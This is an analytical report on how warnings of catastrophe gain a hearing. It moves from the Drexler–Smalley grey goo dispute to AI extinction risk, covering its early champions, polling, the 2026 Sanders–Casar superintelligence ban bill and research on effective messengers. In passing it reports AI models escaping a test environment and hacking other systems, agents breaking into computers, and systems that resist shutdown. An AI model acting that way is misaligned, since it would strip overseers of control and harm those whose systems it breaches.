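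Scientists still found his word useful. By 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was using "nanotechnology" for any work at a scale of 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which included a lot of ordinary chemistry and physics. American physical scientists worried that biomedical research was getting most of the new money, and lobbyists saw nanotechnology as a way to interest Congress in the physical sciences. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Its budget grew from $270 million to $961 million by 2004, according to Bennett and Sarewitz.

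Three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He argued that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity and that scientists should give up some of the research. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, responded in Science that researchers needed to "divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, then spread the fear much further.

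### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the best-known scientific advocate of the new programme, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. Controlling a chemical reaction would take many tiny "fingers", which would be too fat to fit in the available space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied in an open letter. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduces the exchange that followed in Chemical & Engineering News, which went roughly like this:

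1. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in position, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already do chemistry without fingers.
2. Smalley answered that the enzymes and ribosomes we know work only in water, so machines that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology.
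3. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers and conveyors would bring molecules together in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.
4. Smalley said that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. In his view, Drexler had never shown that more than a very short list of reactions would work this way.

They also accused each other of doing harm. Drexler thought Smalley was dismissing the danger to protect research funding. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," after reading schoolchildren's essays about nanotechnology and finding that most of the writers were deeply worried about self-replicating robots.

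The format may have made the two sides look further apart than they were. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that magazines like this one reduced complicated uncertainties to two opposing positions. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his work in the field, and he had given keynote speeches at Foresight Institute conferences in 1995 and 1997.

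### Why grey goo left the agenda

British scientists soon shifted attention from self-replicating robots to the health risks of tiny particles. In November 2003 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on a workshop where many participants thought such robots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health. The two academies' main report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research on the particles' effects and for rules to control exposure.

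There is good evidence that scientists not only disagreed with Drexler but also wanted to exclude him. In April 2003, Peterson testified at a congressional hearing on the technology's effects on society, but no futurists attended the programme's own workshop on the subject that December. The Foresight Institute's *Let the nanotech wars begin* complains that the programme considered Drexler's proposals "too far out" even for a feasibility study. The timing suggests that money mattered. Chemistry had not changed much since Smalley spoke at Drexler's conferences, but researchers now had a large budget that public fear might threaten.

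Concern about "grey goo", or runaway self-replicating machines, would probably have faded even with a more respectable champion. Garfinkel (1990) challenged the technical basis of Drexler's ideas a decade before critics had a national nanotechnology programme to protect. Joy's warning met much the same response despite his prominence as a computer scientist, though he was not a chemist and had drawn on Drexler's work. Drexler himself played down the danger in June 2004. *Nanotechnology grey goo myths* (2004), a press release for a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, quotes him as saying that such machines are possible in theory but "cannot be built with today's nanotechnology toolset". He added that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines.

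Experts had not proved Drexler wrong. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing could do, and recommended experiments to find out. According to an essay posted by the Foresight Institute, none of the programme's money had gone to such experiments. Drexler's reputation may therefore have cost the subject a modest research budget, but technical doubts better explain why governments did not act on grey goo.

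His warning still had some effect. The record of the April 2003 hearing lists Joy's essay and Crichton's novel as triggers for the debate about the technology's risks. Fear of the danger he described helped create an audience for scientists worried about a different one.

### A fairer test

The two cases compare as follows:

| | Asteroid impacts | Self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke first? | Established astronomers, from 1941 | Drexler, in 1986 |
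| Were they fringe? | Not among scientists, but many people found the subject funny | Yes, to most specialists, but not to journalists |
| What changed, and when? | Survey goals in 1998 and 2005, a NASA defence role in 2016, DART in 2022 | Public alarm from 2000 to 2003, then a shift to particle toxicity |
| What else could explain it? | A comet, a false alarm, cheap telescopes, plans for a crewed mission | Technical doubts, no visible event, researchers' fear of losing funds |

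The experts' interests also differed. Astronomers who took the asteroid danger seriously could hope for new telescopes, while chemists who took grey goo seriously could expect trouble with their funding. Two cases are too few to show how much this or Drexler's low standing mattered.

A proper sample would start with warnings recorded before anyone knew their outcomes. Researchers could draw them at random from old petitions, letters to newspapers and testimony to legislatures, and include false alarms. Someone who did not know the outcome would then rate each messenger's standing at the time, the strength of the evidence and the cost of the remedy. The researchers would follow every warning for the same period, perhaps 30 years, and record attention, agreement and policy separately.

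The sample would have to be large because success is rare. If 2% of outsiders' warnings and 10% of respected figures' warnings led to a law, about 135 warnings from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 4%, the researchers would need over 1,100 from each group. Even then, the difference might exist because outsiders chose harder problems. The most useful cases would be ones where an outsider and a respected figure independently gave the same warning at about the same time to different audiences.

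## How AI risk moved from internet forums to legislatures

Respected scientists gave the first warnings that machines might outthink people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should eventually expect machines to take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design better machines until they far surpassed human ability. Hardly anyone acted on either warning, since no such machine was in sight. The people who began campaigning about the danger after 2000 had much less standing.

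### The early champions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was active on internet mailing lists for people who hoped technology would end ageing and greatly extend human abilities. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that building one would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it suitable goals, a problem researchers now call alignment.

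Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work. It reports that many leading researchers credit his writing, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. (Transformer's main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research.)

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, belonged to the same futurist circles but had a doctorate and a university post. In a 2003 paper he imagined an AI that turned the whole Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal was to make paperclips. He meant the example to show that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal and enough ability could destroy humanity without being hostile.

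Both men were fringe mainly to AI specialists, much as Drexler was to chemists. They asked politely for more research, and some rich technologists gave money. The investor Peter Thiel funded the institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a donor after reading Yudkowsky's essays.

### How AI researchers saw them

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers reported that they were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion. David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

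Krueger entered the field around 2013 and remembers open mockery at first. By about 2016, when he told strangers at conferences that he worked on preventing AI from killing everyone, they would say "that's cool" and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

Some of this suspicion arose because LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers still publish, also hosted posts on transhumanism and confident claims about how future AIs would reason. Krueger wrote there that some established academics concluded its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel certain.

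The early groups also partly isolated themselves. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual conferences, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. An academic could therefore have overlooked their work without knowing their reputation.

There is little evidence that the association ruined careers or kept good papers out of print. Krueger became a professor at Cambridge before moving to Montreal. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented the subject as ordinary engineering. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called the field "nascent" and said it had no conference of its own, but noted that the main AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. This evidence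 would not include researchers who chose another subject to protect their careers.

An anonymous survey can help show whether experts agreed with the warning but kept quiet. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. About 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted it lower.

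These researchers were more sympathetic than the jokes about Mars suggest, but about 63% thought that work on the control problem was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. Most seem to have believed that this work could wait, which is different from being afraid to mention the danger. The survey also took place after several famous people had spoken about the danger, so it cannot show what experts privately thought in 2005.

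### Famous names, 2012 to 2016

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the more prominent people who took up AI risk. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded a centre at Cambridge to study risks to human survival. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark and Tallinn helped to found, began work the next month.

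Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and reached a far larger audience than the internet forums had. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by many AI experts, which called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research.

The early champions' influence on this group is fairly easy to trace. Tallinn had come to the subject through Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's book cites Yudkowsky repeatedly. The influence on Russell was smaller. He and Peter Norvig had already ended the 1995 first edition of their standard AI textbook by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. The 2009 edition referred readers to Yudkowsky for more detail on how to design a friendly AI.

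Russell had excellent credentials, but according to Krueger, many machine learning researchers dismissed him too. They associated him with an older kind of AI that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, was replacing. The three best-known deep learning researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the danger at the time.

Yudkowsky's reputation may have already made it harder for Russell to get a hearing on AI risk. But deep learning researchers had other reasons to resist, which a better first messenger would not have changed. Their methods had just begun to work after years of neglect, and human-level AI still looked distant.

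### Hinton and the 2023 statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, but none of them did. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers.

At the end of May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments that scientists and experts had "called on the world to act". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of such predictions, recounts this episode and objects that Guterres presented a divided field as united. LeCun, for example, still thought the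 fear was misplaced.

Hinton and Bengio had long known of the warnings about AI, but they say they changed their minds about timing because of the systems themselves. Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Bengio told a Senate committee in July 2023 that he and others had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades.

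Even Krueger, one of the early advocates, needed evidence of technical progress before the danger seemed close. He recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that he did not expect to see real AI in his lifetime until he heard about deep learning.

But the statement owed much to the early network. Krueger had a role in it, according to For Humanity, a podcast about AI risk. He then spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview by a sceptic. Researchers had mocked him at conferences ten years earlier.

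Experts' estimates of the danger changed less than their priorities. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in an earlier survey, but the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from 48% to 70%. The later survey covered more conferences, so the two groups are not identical, but the results suggest that many researchers who already thought the danger possible had come to see it as urgent.

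### From September to December 2026

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, shared the stage with Steve Bannon, an early alarmist about COVID-19. Other speakers included a Republican senator, a Catholic archbishop, a union president, a mother whose son had killed himself after using a chatbot, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

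The speakers agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Bannon also wanted the president to act alone because Congress would take too long, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Several hundred people attended the summit. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

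The event followed unusual warnings from the industry. That weekend, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies should be responsible for policing safety and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

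Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules
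- up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a foreign policy of seeking similar bans abroad

The first definition is very broad because it covers systems that only match human abilities and those that someone could easily modify to do so. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

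Foreign and international institutions also took up the warning. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

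A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's suggested measure of ability would be easy to game, but offered to collaborate. A company could abandon such a voluntary limit whenever a competitor got ahead.

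### Attention, agreement and enacted policy

Politicians and journalists now pay far more attention to AI risk than they did in 2022. It is harder to tell how much attention the public pays. In July 2026, before the September warnings, few people named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. In The Argument, a magazine that polls voters, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to the public. His colleague Lakshya cited abortion as a precedent. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened.

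In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

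Laws have advanced much less. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will have similar rules from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union can inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The campaigners in Washington wanted a limit on how capable an AI may be, but none of these laws sets one.

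### Polling by party

Most Democrats and most Republicans worry about AI, but Democrats are more worried. The September AP-NORC figures come from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The others come from three YouGov articles: *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

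| Date | View | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| March 2026 | Concerned that some technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
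| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The first and third rows are the most useful because they compare the same groups on the same subject. Liberals became much more worried over three years, while conservatives hardly changed. The gap may also be very recent, since Clearer Thinking found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

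Liberals may be reacting to Trump, who has promoted AI and resisted regulating it, or to Sanders, or worrying about data centres. These polls cannot separate the causes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that the subject could become politicised, and gave climate change as its example. In 2026, the gaps on AI are still less than half as large as those on climate change.

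Neither party owns the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Support for keeping AI under human control was similar in both parties, so this goal remains a valence issue. A ban or a pause is more likely to divide people because it would have obvious economic costs.

### What the early champions gained and cost

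Advances in AI best explain when the issue spread. Political attention rose sharply after ChatGPT, and again in 2026 after AI agents had broken into computer systems and insiders had warned of worse. Reporting on the September poll, the Associated Press described loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. Developments in China also fit this explanation, since the editors of a Communist Party journal had little reason to consider American academics' views of LessWrong.

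The early groups had more influence on what people asked for. As Kingdon's framework would predict, their ideas have reappeared in other people's proposals. The Sanders and Casar bill targets "superintelligence", the disempowerment of humanity and systems that resist shutdown, all of which Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues had discussed for years. Turing and Good had already described the basic danger, so others could have worked out these ideas, but it would have been hard to develop them, recruit researchers and write legislation in the few years after ChatGPT's release.

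They also left a supply of trained people. According to Transformer, applications to one of the main training programmes for alignment researchers rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and academic interest has grown so much that universities are "not hurting for students".

The early advocates' reputation probably reduced academic attention to the subject, but this lost fewer useful years of research than it might seem. Before about 2012, researchers had no systems resembling today's to study, and much of the work they might have done would have concerned machines that nobody went on to build. Delay did more harm in the late 2010s, when a university could still afford to train a competitive language model. But by then the main conferences were holding safety workshops, and the belief that human-level AI was far away may have kept more people out of the field than embarrassment did.

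The early champions may have brought the danger closer. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create the companies whose products later convinced Hinton of the danger. Without the early champions, fewer people might have been ready to deal with advanced AI, but it might also have arrived later.

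### Industry's interests and present harms

Some critics object to the issue because of where it came from and who benefits from it. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the pursuit of human-level AI to futurist movements with roots in eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm their systems already do. Transformer describes a related tactic, "safety-washing", in which companies warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people to build it.

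Krueger replies that researchers were worrying about AI safety before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies cannot have invented the issue to sell products. The dates support his argument, but companies can still exploit an existing worry. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits, for example, might suit a company that already has one of the most capable models. The public seems alert to this, since 74% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

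The industry's political spending is better evidence that concern about AI risk does not mainly serve the industry. At the September event, Sanders accused AI executives of funding campaigns against candidates who want strict rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who also spoke there, had lost a congressional primary centred on AI safety. A company that wanted fear of AI only for publicity would also gain little from a bill that includes prison sentences.

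The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms has less support. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. But politicians have limited time, so a bill on superintelligence could still displace one on child safety even if voters care about both. Megan Garcia, the mother who spoke in Washington, told Curi that she did not want Congress to trade a good child safety law for a bad AI law.

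Another concern is who gets to define the danger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that a fairly small, close-knit community had outsized influence on policy and relied heavily on trust and reputation. Members of such a group can all make the same mistake. Officials who now defer to the community may ignore its critics without reading them, as outsiders once ignored the community's own arguments.

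## Evidence and advice on who should speak about AI risk

People who want governments to act on AI risk disagree about who should make the case. Some would leave it mostly to experts who advise officials in private. Others want street protests, paid YouTube videos, or an alliance with unions and worried parents. None of them has much direct evidence, because experiments on AI communication usually vary the message and rarely the speaker.

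### Tests of the speaker

The most direct test concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Each text described either AI's environmental benefits or its drawbacks, and attributed the information to either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Compared with people who read nothing, their ratings changed by:

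| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Drawbacks | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message mattered a great deal, but the speaker made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. One such result could easily arise by chance. But scientists and journalists are both conventional sources, and people might respond quite differently to a protester, a self-taught theorist or a politician from the other party, especially if the subject were extinction.

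Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated scripts about AI as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A few weeks later, a second script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. The new script was much more persuasive and horrified many participants.

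This fits the history of the pandemic, when people whom no speaker had convinced changed their minds after hospitals filled up. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole effect.

Appeals to authority also did badly in the informal poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, where the argument from expert opinion did worst of all the arguments for taking AI risk seriously. AI Impacts calls this poll "small and scrappy", so it is only weak evidence that listing famous signatories may persuade fewer people than campaigners expect.

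Surveys of trust are a weaker guide, because people can trust a speaker without changing their minds. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans' trusted sources on AI safety included university researchers and international bodies, while one in five people trusted nobody. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that people are suspicious of AI scientists mainly because they fear the research is having dangerous unintended consequences. People may be less suspicious of a scientist who warns about those consequences than of one who denies them.

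Legislators may care more than the public does about who is speaking. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They argue that credible academics helped keep these laws bipartisan, and that advocates whom legislators associate with one party, such as civil rights groups or technology executives, can provoke opposition from the other. But only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, and the case studies include no failed bills, many of which academics may also have supported.

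### Extinction or everyday harms

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

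The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
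|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the 15 near-newcomers lowered their estimate, even though Soares belongs to a group that AI academics long regarded as fringe. But people who found the book's title absurd probably did not attend, and the audience's median estimate started at 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Only 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the paper. The event shows that Soares could shift the views of some curious people in an hour, but not that he is a good messenger for the general public.

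In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about harms people can already see. They think most people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

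This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect. Someone alarmed by all 18 would still have had to rank some last. The most popular message also may not be the most useful. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People also want safety rules when nobody mentions a speaker. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI rules whose features varied at random. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. This preference was no different on the left than on the right, but it was weaker among people with high incomes, good education and professional jobs.

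None of these invented rules came from a named politician. Party endorsements have changed opinions on other policies, so support for a real bill could be much more divided once a president or party leader takes a side.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that AI safety had two political advantages, its experts' credibility and the public's genuine support for regulation. He thought a popular movement would endanger both.

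Leicht argues that few people outside AI safety know much about the field, so protests would shape the reputation of everything called "AI safety", including experts at research institutes that had nothing to do with the protests. Opponents could strengthen the association by pointing out that protest groups and institutes probably share donors. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but he thinks this is very unlikely for a movement that the field's own donors created.

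On public support, Leicht cites the 99 senators who voted in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. They had heard loud opposition to the ban from people such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and took it as a sign of how many voters felt. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition, he argues, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. The reasoning is the same as in models of biased advice, since a crowd that would have turned up whatever voters thought gives a politician no information about their views.

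He also doubts that a movement would stay on the subject. The right policy changes with the technology, and a campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would already be useless. Road safety campaigners can change their demands and still check whether deaths are falling, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Members may therefore turn to more tangible causes, such as the environment or hostility to technology companies.

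Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations, each speaking for a particular group such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. These groups would attract less suspicion because they would not look like part of the AI safety field. But he also says Trump administration officials were already tracing the field's donations. If they traced money to a youth group or a union, that group's support could look as artificial as a protest movement's.

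### Saying it plainly

Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks the pursuit of respectability is the real mistake. He devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In his view, most voters and politicians have never heard the warning about extinction, so they have not rejected it. Policy organisations, he says, act as if the main difficulty is persuading people, and so worry too much about how they look.

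Soares gives similar advice. He thinks people who fear extinction often talk to officials about a milder danger, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, because they expect it to sound more acceptable. This uses up the meeting, and the official may be puzzled if the same people return a year later to warn of extinction. Soares also thinks people who sound embarrassed by their own view teach listeners to find it embarrassing.

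Some people who share much of Soares's concern disagree with him. They think a bill that openly aimed to prevent extinction would have been easier to attack, and that officials have become more receptive mainly because AI has improved. Someone who puts the danger at 25% may also hedge out of honesty. Heninger's advice to state uncertainty openly is compatible with some of what Soares wants, since a speaker can be unsure how large a risk is but confident that it is too large.

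The Harvard event is poor evidence for plain speaking because everyone heard the same version of the talk. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear it with or without hedges.

Alfour's claim about awareness is easier to check and has some support. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million. Creators already have their regular viewers' trust, which a campaign group cannot easily match. But payment gives critics a reason to call the warning an advertisement, and views do not show that anyone changed their mind.

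### A broader base

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field left the public out for too long. The people it interviews want to start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and to treat extinction as the extreme end of worries people already have. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says that rich men in San Francisco's technology industry talking about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He calls the everyday problems "symptoms" of unaccountable power held by a few investors and executives.

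John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, wants communities to hear about the issue from their own ordinary members instead of from "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* warns that when experts correct people's mistakes about data centres, listeners may hear only that clever people think they are stupid.

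Leicht objects that extinction would be dropped from any law such a coalition passed. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the law will reflect the groups that took part. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. Leicht fears the reverse, that a campaign about present harms will displace the issue of extinction, which the experiments did not test. The best evidence would come from comparing a coalition's first demands with the bill it eventually supports.

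### Pressure from outside

Protest groups think private advice has achieved too little. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists some achievements of that advice, including transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump then cancelled the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, says a pause is already popular and the group's job is to turn that support into action.

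Protesters also hope to make more moderate proposals easier to pass. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of a report on AI activism by the research group Social Change Lab, cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed, but Rogers says that moderate groups working on insulation then won policy changes. She adds that violence can have the opposite effect and damage a whole movement's reputation.

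AI protests have mostly been too small and too mild to test this. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI combines a radical demand with moderate tactics, and groups like that did little to help moderates in the experiments on radical flanks. Michaël Trazzi chose a more extreme but still peaceful tactic in 2025, a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

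### Threats and violence

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist purportedly made a threat. Reports described the activist as a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house.

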